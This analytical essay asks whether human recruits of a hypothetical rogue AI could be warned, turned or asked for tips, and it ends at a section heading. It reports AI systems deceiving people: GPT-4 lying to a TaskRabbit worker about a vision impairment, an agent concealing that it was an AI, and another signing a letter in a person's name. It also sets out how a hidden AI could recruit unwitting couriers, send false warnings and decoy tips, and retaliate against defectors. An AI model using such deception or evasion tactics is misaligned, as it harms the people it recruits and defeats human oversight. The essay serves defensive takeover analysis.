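Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which deals mainly with human leaders who use AI to seize power, calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

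Machines that obey one person would remove that check. A leader who used an AI workforce to develop weapons would have no employees who might blow the whistle. Strikes would achieve little once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually replace even his closest allies. Most of the military routes to a coup that Forethought describes require armies to have deployed autonomous weapons. The armies need not be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

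The same reasoning applies when an AI wants power for itself. Forethought also raises the possibility that a leader could stage a successful coup with AI systems he wrongly believes he controls, and then lose power to them. He would be a recruit of the highest rank without knowing it, and would have little left to offer by the time he had a reason to defect.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems will be able to mine, manufacture, generate power and repair themselves with no human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who has covered delivery robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel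 Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he expects enormous pressure to automate, because whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI will gain huge economic and military advantages.

Before then, an AI would need some people, and Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. They would need no special skills, since they would wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because the work that robots can't do is spread all over the world. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site even if robots can do 99 percent of the work, and people everywhere climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces. He also doesn't think workers would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

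These estimates concern what it would take to keep an AI civilisation running. Winning might take only a few dozen human helpers, and millions of other people might then keep the power stations going because they had no better way to survive. Sable's plague creates that kind of dependence by giving people cancer, so that they rely on a smaller version of Sable to design their individual treatments. Androids replace those who die. If Lee is right, such workers would have a great deal of power over the AI, but only if they stopped work together, since one defector among ten million would hardly matter.

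Shulman doubts that organised resistance could succeed at that stage. Once an AI controlled a country's government and armed forces, he told Patel, it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones and crush any rebellion. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten far better-armed Americans. Shulman answered that ethical, legal and reputational constraints had held the Americans back, and that AI would be very good at finding and following individuals. He thought that anyone who hoped to stop the takeover would have to do so much earlier. His argument therefore doesn't rule out defections while the AI is still in hiding and its helpers live in countries with working police forces.

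### Recruits devoted to the AI

An AI would not need to deceive or watch people who wanted it to win. Some might share its aims. A paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, as Gizmodo reported, described how sympathisers who see advanced machines as a stage of evolution might help an AI escape. Others might care little about its aims but love it, or have nobody else to talk to. Sable looks for such people when it befriends the isolated. Devotees can also be useful without knowing any secrets. In the same story, neighbours play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, one of the mishaps that let the virus spread.

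For a recruit attached to the AI, defecting would be rather like informing on a relative in the 'Ndrangheta, because the defenders want to shut the AI down and would be asking him to help destroy what he loves. Chail's case is still the closest real example of such attachment, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot could keep a recruit's loyalty after the police had offered him a way out.

Shulman warned that propaganda from a superhuman chatbot would be no "magic weapon", because people are quite resistant to persuasion. This applies better to the average person than to the most susceptible. If only one user in 100,000 would commit a crime for the sake of an AI companion, a system with 100 million users would still have 1,000 such people, and it would already be talking to all of them. Sable gets this kind of opportunity when its smaller version is released to the public and it can build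 a file on everyone.

Those thousand people would rarely have the jobs that mattered, though. If one person in 10,000 works in a suitable laboratory or data centre, a thousand devotees would include an average of 0.1 such workers. (All these rates are invented.) The AI would have to court the right technician, or resort to bribes and blackmail, which create weaker ties. But renting a building takes no special skill. The landlord in Karnofsky's scenario could be almost anyone with a clean record and some of the AI's money. If the AI gave that job to a devotee, it would be trusting the address to one of the people least willing to reveal it.

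## Do recruits know whom they serve?

A Viet Cong guerrilla knew which army he was in. A courier whom a rogue AI hires for an afternoon may know nothing about his employer except a username. What the defenders would have to tell him depends on what he is missing. He could be in any of four states:

1. He doesn't know that his employer is an AI.
2. He knows that it is an AI, but takes it for an ordinary one working for some person or company.
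3. He doesn't know that the work does harm.
4. He suspects something and avoids finding out.

These states can overlap. A courier who thinks a human shopkeeper has sent him with a harmless parcel is wrong about both the employer and the work. An admirer who rents a server for an escaped AI may know whom he serves and still be mistaken about the consequences, because he believes the AI means no harm. A recruit who avoids finding out is a harder case, because he has a reason to ask questions and has decided not to.

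### What workers on RentAHuman can see

Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman is the most direct evidence of how little online workers can learn about their employers. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch, they downloaded all 303 task listings that its public interface returned. Each record included an account number whose prefix showed how the poster had connected. The site's server assigned the prefix, so posters could not fake it. People using the ordinary web page posted 204 of the listings. Another 52 came from software with an access key, and 47 came through a connection designed for AI agents. The separate field for the type of employer was useless because it read "human" for almost every listing, however the poster had connected.

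A software channel doesn't prove that an AI was acting on its own, since a person can write a script or approve each post. The two researchers looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's computer, a mistake that software is more likely to make than a person. Software probably wrote these posts, but a person may still have chosen the goal.

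Much of the abuse on the site was clearly posted by people. One web listing offered $60 an hour to someone who would impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings. The number of abusive listings is uncertain, because the paper's table of abuse types adds up to 35 while its test of screening rules counts 51. The sample covers only the site's first weeks, and more than half of the listings date from launch week.

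Even with an honest label, a worker would not know what a task was for. Seven of the listings were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. That is almost certainly harmless, but someone planning a burglary would ask the same question.

Later data show more varied labels, but these are no easier to check. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 agent listings appeared under only 20 names, so they may reflect the habits of a few posters. The labels come from users or the platform, and nothing in the public data confirms them. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that most listings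 come from people who run or use agents, and that the site tells people from agents by how users identify themselves. A rogue AI could therefore identify itself as a person.

Employers learn much more about the workers than the workers learn about them. Employers asked for evidence of the worker's identity in about 31 percent of the listings that YeckehZaare studied, and for a photograph as proof of the work in 37 percent.

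Workers can also mistake a person for an AI. In October, someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The employer was a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, somebody accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Pérez Colomé found no explanation of what the video was for, and the worker evidently took the job without one.

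Some people will apply for a job even when the employer is openly an AI. An account called "Bubo Dangerson", which had connected through the channel for agents, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar counted 31 applications. As such jobs become normal, more recruits will probably know that they work for an AI and see nothing suspicious in it. Warning them that "your employer may be an AI" would then be useless.

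### Agents that concealed what they were

An AI can keep applicants from knowing what it is without lying. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed candidates by phone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless a candidate asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and deter good applicants. Some applicants knew, including computer science students who applied out of curiosity.

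PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs treated Luna's omission as something to catch and prevent. According to Fortune, the company also employs the shop's two full-time workers itself, with guaranteed pay, so they have a human employer to complain to, which a rogue AI's recruits would lack. Luna kept quiet for an ordinary commercial reason, and a rogue AI would have that reason as well as stronger ones.

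In the best-known case of an AI lying to a worker, the researchers did more of the work than many retellings suggest. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get help from a person. In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them. The prompt also included the task of hiring a human to open a 2Captcha account and a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The researchers also provided a debit card with $250 on it, according to the critical essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*. The model had no good tool for using web pages, so a researcher simulated one, the centre acknowledged in a note quoted in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*.

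The worker found the request odd and asked whether he was dealing with a robot. Boing Boing (2023) reports that GPT-4, when prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, a lie the researchers had not suggested, and he helped.

The episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone by itself, but it does show how little it can take to settle a worker's doubts. This worker guessed correctly and asked about it, but he had no way to check the answer.

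Even when a recruit can check who an employer is, checking may not help much, because an AI can use the name of a real, reputable person. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an agent called Cass, which the mathematician Hannah Fry and a software engineer built as an experiment. When Fry's team asked Cass to report a pothole, it did so, then also wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with her name.

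### People who worked for hidden employers

In false-flag recruitment, a spy persuades someone to work for them by pretending to represent somebody else. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, gives an example in his memoir, *Man Without a Face* (1997). One of his agents posed as a Dane working for Danish military intelligence and persuaded a woman at a NATO headquarters to pass him information. She was a devout Catholic, and when her conscience troubled her, the service arranged for a false Danish priest to hear her confession. The story rests largely on Wolf's word, but the method would suit an AI. In a single afternoon, an AI could play several roles itself, such as the employer, a satisfied former worker and a lawyer who confirms that everything is legal, whereas Wolf needed a second officer to play the priest.

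Online hiring has already made such deception easier. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an agent of China in the United States, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company. He told prosecutors he received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with security clearances. He paid some of the people he found to write reports, without telling them the reports were for the Chinese government.

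The nearest precedent for a courier who does a harmless-looking job is the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Two young women smeared a nerve agent on his face. They said men posing as television producers had hired them for a prank show and paid them for earlier pranks on strangers. Once in custody, the women had a strong incentive to describe the men, but four North Korean suspects had flown out on the day of the murder. Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, arguing that the women knew what they were doing. The prosecutors later dropped the case against one and accepted a plea to a lesser charge from the other. Even a person who knew nothing may have trouble proving it, so how the law treats unwitting helpers would affect any offer to an AI's recruits.

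Other helpers know that something is wrong but not whom they are helping. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a host plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Christina Chapman of Arizona began hosting laptops after a stranger on LinkedIn asked her in 2020 to be the American face of a company. Federal agents found more than 90 laptops in her home in October 2023. The scheme had placed workers at 309 American companies, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

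Prosecutors quoted messages in which Chapman asked her contacts to find someone else to complete certain employment forms, because she could go to prison for falsifying federal documents. So she knew she was taking part in a fraud. But she could be guilty of the crimes she admitted, which included wire fraud and identity theft, without knowing that the workers were North Korean. A warning might have shocked her if it mentioned North Korea, but not if it mentioned only the fraud she already knew about.

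Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many laptop hosts or money mules knew what they were part of. The FBI has better figures for a related group, the victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2024 it began tracing and directly contacting people who were still sending money to fraudsters. By early 2025 it had reached more than 4,000 people, about three quarters of whom had not realised they were being cheated. The FBI estimated that its warnings had saved them more than $280 million. Even if that estimate is too high, it suggests that many people change what they are doing when an official contacts them about their own case. But these victims had a reason to listen because they were losing money, whereas a paid recruit would be giving up an income.

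Some money mules carry on after being warned. The FBI's category of witting mules includes people whom bank staff have told about the fraud, and the FBI says witting mules are motivated by money or an unwillingness to acknowledge their role. An elderly woman in Missouri moved money for a man she had met online, and kept doing so after her bank and the police told her to stop. She eventually pleaded guilty and recorded a public warning. To believe the police, she would have had to accept that both the relationship and the transfers were fraudulent. A recruit who has spent months confiding in an AI would be in much the same position.

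### Telling recruits the truth

Defenders could reach recruits through hiring platforms, payment companies or public appeals. A platform is the best place to start, since it can write to everyone who took a job from a suspicious account. RentAHuman could see that a single account had posted 20 listings under three names, which would have looked to workers like three employers. It also holds payments in escrow until the work is done, so it could stop a payment and tell the worker why.

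Mehta and Deshkumar also propose measures that would work before anyone has identified a rogue AI. Platforms would have to label employers accurately, show whether a listing came from the web page or from software, and display a warning on risky types of task. Their seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm, so platforms would not need to put warnings on every listing. The rules catch crude abuse, but a careful employer could evade them by rewording its listings or dividing a large job among several accounts.

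Such measures stop working when the employer leaves the platform. The rule for detecting payment or contact outside the site flagged 18 listings, some of which sent workers to WhatsApp or Telegram. An AI could use a platform to find a courier and then give him his next ten jobs by private message, though the platform would still have a record of the first job.

Payment companies could then trace some of the recruits, since banks know their customers' names and addresses. But in the United States and Britain, bank staff who report a suspicious payment generally cannot legally tell the customer about the report, because a guilty customer might destroy evidence. Police who wanted to warn an innocent courier would have to contact him themselves or arrange for the bank to do it lawfully. And if the AI paid in cryptocurrency straight to the courier's own wallet, there might be no company that could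 identify him.

A public appeal can reach people whom no company can identify, but its wording matters a great deal. Suppose that one odd job in 10,000 serves a rogue AI. A vague appeal, such as one to anybody who has delivered a package for a stranger, might fit 90 percent of the AI's jobs and 1 percent of innocent ones. A worker who recognised his job in it should put the chance that he had served the AI at less than 1 percent. If the appeal named the street, the hour and the colour of the box, it might fit only one innocent job in 100,000. He should then put the chance at about 90 percent. (All these rates are invented, and the detailed appeal is assumed to fit the same share of the AI's jobs.)

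Britain's security service, MI5, gave this kind of detail in November 2025, when it warned people in Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles that it linked to Chinese intelligence. The profiles supposedly belonged to headhunters. Anyone who had dealt with either one could recognise the name, without having to work out that the recruiter was a spy.

However, the defenders can write a detailed appeal only if they have already found one of the jobs, and publishing the details shows the AI which one. A message sent through the platform is just as specific but isn't public. A public appeal would make most sense for jobs that the AI already knows the police have discovered, such as one that ended in an arrest.

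Defenders can also ask for help before they know whether the employer is a person or an AI. If they find a suspicious laboratory, for example, a courier can tell them where he collected its equipment even if he never learns that he worked for an AI. A recruit can therefore give a tip without completing the first of the four steps to a useful defection, which is to suspect whom he serves. That step matters more when the defenders want him to do something difficult, such as staying in contact with the AI while reporting to them.

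Today it isn't clear who would be responsible for telling a recruit whom he serves. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that AI agents can affect people who neither gave them authority nor operate them, and argue that these people need separate ways to receive notice, challenge what happened and obtain a remedy. A hired courier would benefit from the same arrangements, and a hiring platform could set them up before any emergency.

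### How the AI could answer

An AI that expected warnings could prepare its recruits to dismiss real ones. It might tell new workers that fraudsters often pose as the platform or the police, which is true and so sounds like responsible advice. The AI could also send false messages in the defenders' name, which would make it harder for recruits to trust a genuine offer.

After a warning, the AI could deny everything, as GPT-4 did, or admit a small part of the truth. It might say that it is an AI, but that a company runs it and the police have confused it with another system. A worker who already knew his employer was an AI might find this convincing. The AI could also write to every recruit within seconds of a public appeal, before most of them had heard about it.

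With pieceworkers, though, a reply carries a risk. A courier who did one job three weeks ago may not connect it with an appeal on the news, but he will make the connection if his former employer suddenly writes to tell him to ignore the police. Silence might serve the AI better, but it would leave the defenders' claims unchallenged. Replying is safer when the AI already talks to the recruit every day, because a reassuring message then looks normal. A recruit who has dealt with the AI for a long time also has more reason to believe what it says.

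### When ignorance ends

A recruit who has run a few errands probably hasn't defected mainly because he doesn't know whom he serves. Once he finds out, he has little other reason to stay loyal, and he may be angry at the deception, which would give him a motive to defect that a volunteer lacks.

A personal warning also makes quitting silently less attractive. A recruit who hears a general appeal on the radio can assume nobody will trace him, but if the platform writes to him about a job he did on 4 March, he knows the defenders can find him. The message therefore raises *d*, his estimate of the chance of being caught. But it may also raise *r*, the chance of retaliation, because he learns that his former employer is dangerous and knows where he lives.

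The warning also has to come early. After one errand, a recruit can truthfully say that he suspected nothing. By the tenth he may have noticed the false names and the odd hours, and every job he accepts after that gives him more to explain to the police and more reason to avoid the truth, as happens with the mules the FBI calls witting. Platforms that waited for proof of a rogue AI before warning workers would give them time to reach that point.

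A recruit devoted to the AI may have known from the start what it was. If so, the only new information for him would be that it does harm, and he might refuse to believe that.

Defenders also have to notice something before they can warn anyone. Once they find one job, the platform's records might lead them to dozens of other workers in a day. Until then, even if every courier were willing to talk, none would know he had anything to report. If the AI needed secrecy for only a few months, as Sable did, that delay might be enough to protect it.

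## What can a pieceworker betray?

Suppose a platform warns a courier who finished his only job three weeks ago, and he believes the message and wants to help. He may still know little more than a username, two addresses and what a box looked like. A guerrilla who deserts can describe a camp and its commander, and his group loses a fighter. The courier has no group to leave, and the AI loses nothing if he never works for it again.

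Most of what a defection programme offers would be useless to the courier. He doesn't need job training or a way back into civilian life, because he never left it. Prosecutors in Mafia cases could trade a lighter sentence for evidence against a boss, but the courier has never met his employer.

The same loose arrangement has drawbacks for the AI. A pieceworker has little reason to stay loyal and can quit by ignoring a message. An AI that divides a plan into fifty errands also reveals part of it to each of fifty strangers, any of whom might report something odd to the police. Russia and Iran have been taking a similar risk for several years.

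### Saboteurs who work by the job

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes how Russia then turned to hiring people through messaging apps. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95 percent of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was the main motive. The real totals are probably higher, since German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the culprits.

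Recruits for Russian sabotage are usually paid little. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop of police, researchers and journalists held in Warsaw in November 2025. It reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. Some recruits never get the money they were promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car instead of €10,000. Hiring is quick. When workshop participants posed as recruits on Telegram, the recruiters asked for a passport copy or a few personal details, then offered a list of jobs to choose from.

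Ukraine's security service, the SSU, arrested over 700 people for spying, arson or planning explosions between spring 2024 and June 2025, and 175 of them were under 18. Most knew what they were doing, although handlers had deceived some, according to The New Times' *FSB recruited 175 teenagers for sabotage in Ukraine* (2025), which relays figures from the Financial Times. Israeli prosecutors had brought indictments in more than 60 cases of alleged work for Iran by July 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment* reports. Iranian handlers tend to ask for photographs first and assign more serious tasks later. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) lists tasks that include filming ministers' homes, burning cars and following a nuclear scientist as part of an alleged assassination plot.

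An arson attack in London in March 2024 shows how little pieceworkers may know about their employer. Three people in their twenties drove to an industrial estate, set fire to a warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, and filmed the blaze. The video reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old in touch over Telegram with Wagner, a Russian mercenary company. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia, Sahuquillo reports. At best, the three could have led the police to Earl, who could have led them to a Telegram account whose owner was probably out of reach.

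Russia's handlers often rely on someone local, such as Earl, to bring in others, and that person then knows names and plans. A rogue AI might not need a local recruiter. ICCT found that roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. Many also began with a small, low-paid task and moved on to bigger ones for more money. Russia's recruits could probably tell the police more than an AI's pieceworkers could, because the typical saboteur knows an accomplice and may remember several jobs, while an AI's courier might know nobody and remember only one job.

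Anyone who hires many people leaves behind many sets of messages. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* names a Cuban-born dance instructor living in Russia as the recruiter of at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024. An AI has no day job or home address, but its accounts, wallets and computers could similarly lead investigators to it.

### Campaigns that ask people to report

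Ukraine has made reporting easiest. In December 2024 its security service, the SSU, opened a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man", after its Russian counterpart, the FSB. Users enter the app through which they were approached, the target, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname. The SSU promised confidentiality and announced an early total of 1,300 reports. According to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), the total had passed 18,000 by February 2026. That is about 1,300 a month.

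At least one report did what the campaign intended. A student in the Ternopil region reported an attempt to recruit her a few days after attending a police talk. LB.ua quotes an SSU adviser as saying that her report prevented a crime and identified the handler. In The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*, Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the national police's work with young people, said that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over a year and that the police knew of 74 cases in which young people had reported an approach. He gave no figures for the fall.

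Sabotage hasn't stopped. The SSU's *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'*, which announced a new phase of the campaign in 2026, counts over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism so far that year. The authorities solved 249 cases and prevented 84, but the announcement doesn't separate the cases that began with a tip.

Israel's campaign is more of a deterrent. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes the campaign's launch that July under the title "Easy Money, Heavy Cost", with short videos of ordinary men at dinner or out with friends. The penalty can be 15 years in prison. The Jerusalem Post reported that at the launch, Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had uncovered more than 25 cases in a year. The later total of more than 60 covers a longer period and may partly reflect better police work, so it doesn't show that the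 advertisements failed. But a year later officials were still struggling to contain the problem and had asked rabbis to spread the warning.

Britain started later and has even less evidence. The Home Office's *Proxies partner pack* (2026) gives people who work with vulnerable groups a hotline number to pass on, along with a warning from the head of MI5: "If you are a proxy, you are disposable." Callers can stay anonymous. The pack stresses long prison sentences, offers nothing to someone who has already done a job, and contains no results. British counter-terrorism police had 50 percent more national security investigations in July 2026 than at the end of 2025, according to V2 Radio's *Teens being arrested over hostile states using proxies on UK soil* (2026), but the increase could reflect more plots, more reports or both.

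The Ukrainian successes mostly involve people who reported an offer, and many had presumably turned it down. They had committed no crime and had no income to lose by reporting it. Defenders would be asking the courier to report a job after doing it, and none of the three countries seems to have published how many people have done that.

People who refuse to work for an AI could still be useful against it. The AI may have to approach several hundred people to hire fifty, and those who refuse have read the same instructions as those who accept. But they can help only if the instructions look suspicious, as a request to burn a van would. Someone who turns down a $25 delivery will probably soon forget it. The SSU tries to catch such cases by asking people to report tasks that are merely odd, such as delivering an unknown parcel, photographing a building or buying certain materials from a construction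 store.

British and Ukrainian officials can truthfully warn recruits that their handlers may never pay. This part of the campaigns' message would be weaker against an AI, which could pay everyone on time. The payments needed to keep recruits content could be small, such as $25 for a courier.

### How many tips to expect

Tips add up in the same way as betrayals during an AI's secret phase. If *N* workers each send a tip with chance *p*, independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

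1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is 2 percent, an invented figure. The chance of at least one tip is then about 64 percent with 50 workers and over 99 percent with 300. The best argument for taking pieceworkers seriously is that an AI that hires hundreds of them will almost certainly annoy, worry or puzzle at least one enough to call the police.

But a tip helps only if defenders act on it. If they follow up only one tip in ten, the chance per worker drops to 0.2 percent, and the totals fall to about 10 percent and 45 percent. Doubling the share of tips that defenders follow up would help exactly as much as doubling the share of workers who send them, and defenders have more control over follow-up.

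Police would find it hard to follow up on a vague message about a strange box because they receive so many messages about other things. Counter Terrorism Policing, the British police network, receives about 22,000 contacts a year through its hotline and online form, or roughly 60 a day.

An AI could make this worse by sending thousands of false tips. If this cut the share of tips that defenders followed up from one in ten to one in a thousand, the chance with 300 workers would fall from 45 percent to 0.6 percent. Defenders could prioritize tips that come through a hiring platform with a completed job attached, which would be harder for the AI to fake in bulk. Workers would then have to give up their anonymity, and some would rather say nothing.

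### When everyone keeps quiet for the same reason

Real workers wouldn't decide independently. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the AI's cover story satisfies all of them and nobody reports anything. In the other 10 percent of cases the story fails, and each worker has a 20 percent chance of sending a tip. Each worker's overall chance of reporting is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one tip is now only about 10 percent, whether there are 50 workers or 300. Hiring more workers doesn't make the story more likely to fail.

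| Chance of | 50 workers | 300 workers |
|---|---|---|
| at least one tip | 64% | over 99% |
| at least one tip that defenders follow up, at one in ten | 10% | 45% |
| at least two tips | 26% | 98% |
| at least one tip, if all workers share a cover story | 10% | 10% |

Russian handlers telephone elderly Ukrainians, claim to be SSU officers, and ask them to track a soldier or put a package under his car. This story could keep nearly everyone who believes it from reporting the job, because they think they are already helping the security service. LB.ua reports that one military pensioner could not believe, even after his arrest, that he hadn't been working for his own country.

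Family and friendship can also keep a whole group quiet. In December 2026 Israeli authorities announced the arrest of six people in their twenties on suspicion of contact with Iranian intelligence. Five had allegedly photographed sites in three cities for cryptocurrency, and some had used a Telegram group called "The Agents". Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reports that relatives and other people knew about the contact. The police questioned some of these people, which suggests they hadn't reported it. Counting each of them as a separate chance of a tip would have been far too optimistic.

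An AI's scattered workers have fewer such ties, so in this respect they should be more independent than Iran's. The AI could also tell each worker a different story, one he is likely to believe. That might lower *p*, but the AI would lose the advantage of a shared story, because one failure among fifty stories is enough to produce a tip.

A shared shock, such as a widely reported arrest, could also help the defenders by prompting dozens of workers to look back at the same week and report at about the same time. Their tips might arrive after the AI had finished the work it needed them for.

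### What one tip is worth

Polish authorities say that Russian military intelligence planned to attach explosives to drones and attack targets in Poland, Germany and Lithuania, including during matches of the 2024 European football championship. ICCT recounts that a courier moved the explosives between the three countries in cans that looked like tins of corn. If he had reported the cans, the police could have opened them and found the explosives, but nothing inside would have shown that they were meant for drones or for attacks during football matches.

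That tip would still have been valuable, because the cans were dangerous in themselves. A person who reports that a stranger paid him to buy fertiliser has described only a legal purchase, and a busy officer might reasonably close the file. A second tip about the same account, involving a storage unit in the same town, would make the first more interesting. But with 50 workers the chance of two tips is 26 percent, much lower than the chance of one, and the tips may go to police forces in different countries.

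Business records can partly substitute for a second tip. A worker knows about his own job, but the platform has records of every job the account posted, who applied, who accepted, and what the employer wrote to each of them. A payment company can see who else received money from the same source. In one Russian case that RUSI describes, three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from a single broker's wallet, and analysts traced all three payments back through it to the same source. Whoever paid them had not used mixing services or other slow technical methods of hiding the money's origin, though using a broker still obscured who was behind the payments. The saboteurs probably could not have told the police about one another's payments.

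Records hold far more than a worker remembers, but tips are still useful because investigators need to know where to look. RUSI found that authorities usually identify a handler's wallet only after they have arrested someone. Operators of informal exchange desks turn cryptocurrency into cash with few questions and can change wallet addresses in a few clicks. Some companies also don't cooperate. A Ukrainian lawmaker told The Kyiv Independent that, as far as the public knows, Telegram does not answer his government's requests.

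A worker's tip can help a platform find jobs the worker knows nothing about. Suppose an AI spreads 300 jobs evenly over 30 accounts. If one worker reports one username, the platform has a reason to examine ten jobs, and perhaps all 300 if the accounts share a wallet. The AI could reduce this risk by using a new account and a new wallet for every job, but that would take more setup, and a platform might notice many employers who each posted one job and then disappeared.

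Workers can also supply facts that no company holds, such as who opened the door, what the building smelled of, and whether there were other boxes in the hall. The photographs that employers demand as proof of the work may show some of this, but not the smell.

### Tips before defections

For pieceworkers, tips are a more realistic aim than defections. A tip takes ten minutes and a username, and the courier doesn't have to change sides or figure out whom he served. Anonymous reporting would also lower his risk, provided that it doesn't expose him to prosecution. RUSI recommends rewards for people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious financial offers. A reward of $100 would be four times what the courier earned. It would also attract invented stories, so the defenders would do better to pay only after the platform's records confirm the job.

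Some pieceworkers would still be worth turning. If an AI tends to rehire people who did a first job well, as Russian and Iranian handlers do, a courier who reports his second errand might agree to accept a third under police supervision. He would then be an informer, and the police could read the AI's instructions as they arrived on his phone. A local organiser like Earl could offer even more, since he knows other workers and may know the next target. Defenders can't tell in advance which workers are worth turning, but an easy way to find out is to collect tips from everyone and see who is still hearing from the AI.

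## Can an AI detect and punish defectors?

A courier who runs errands under police supervision is safe only as long as the AI thinks he is an ordinary worker. To punish him, the AI would have to notice that somebody had contacted the defenders, identify him, and have some way to hurt him. Punishing him would also have to be worth the risk of exposing itself. The chance of retaliation, *r* in the recruit's decision, is the product of the chances of these four conditions, each given the ones before it.

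Suppose the AI notices 40 percent of contacts, identifies the recruit in 90 percent of those cases, can harm 80 percent of the people it identifies, and finds it worthwhile to harm 10 percent of those. Then *r* is about 3 percent. These figures are invented. But a recruit who knows only that his employer can read his email might put *r* at 80 percent, and he would act on that guess.

### How mafias and rebels punish defectors

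The Sicilian Mafia often took revenge on defectors through their relatives, who were easier to find. In November 1989, weeks after Francesco Marino Mannoia began to cooperate, gunmen killed his mother, sister and aunt. In 1993 mafiosi kidnapped 12-year-old Giuseppe Di Matteo to make his father retract his testimony about the murder of the judge Giovanni Falcone. They held the boy for more than two years and then strangled him.

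Such murders must have kept some people silent, but more than a thousand mafiosi have cooperated since 1991. Revenge can even lead people to defect. Buscetta agreed to talk after his rivals had killed two of his sons, which left him with less to lose and a reason to want those rivals in prison.

Rebels, like the AI, have to find out who is disloyal before they can punish them. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that rebels learn this mostly from civilians who denounce their neighbours. Civilians inform where the armed group is strong enough to protect them from revenge. Where two sides are equally strong, hardly anyone informs for either, so neither can target defectors accurately. Targeted killings are most common where one side dominates an area but doesn't fully control it. Killing people at random tends to backfire, because loyal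 people are then no safer than defectors.

Governments can also protect defectors. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security* reports that the federal programme has protected more than 19,250 witnesses and relatives since 1971, and that nobody has harmed or killed a participant who was following its guidelines and under the Service's active protection. This leaves out anyone who broke the rules, for example by visiting an old friend, and anyone who had left the programme. The Service doesn't give a number for either group. Selection may also help the record, since police, prosecutors, the Marshals and the Justice Department vet candidates before admission, according to the Service's *Witness Security 2024* (2023).

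### Noticing contact with the police

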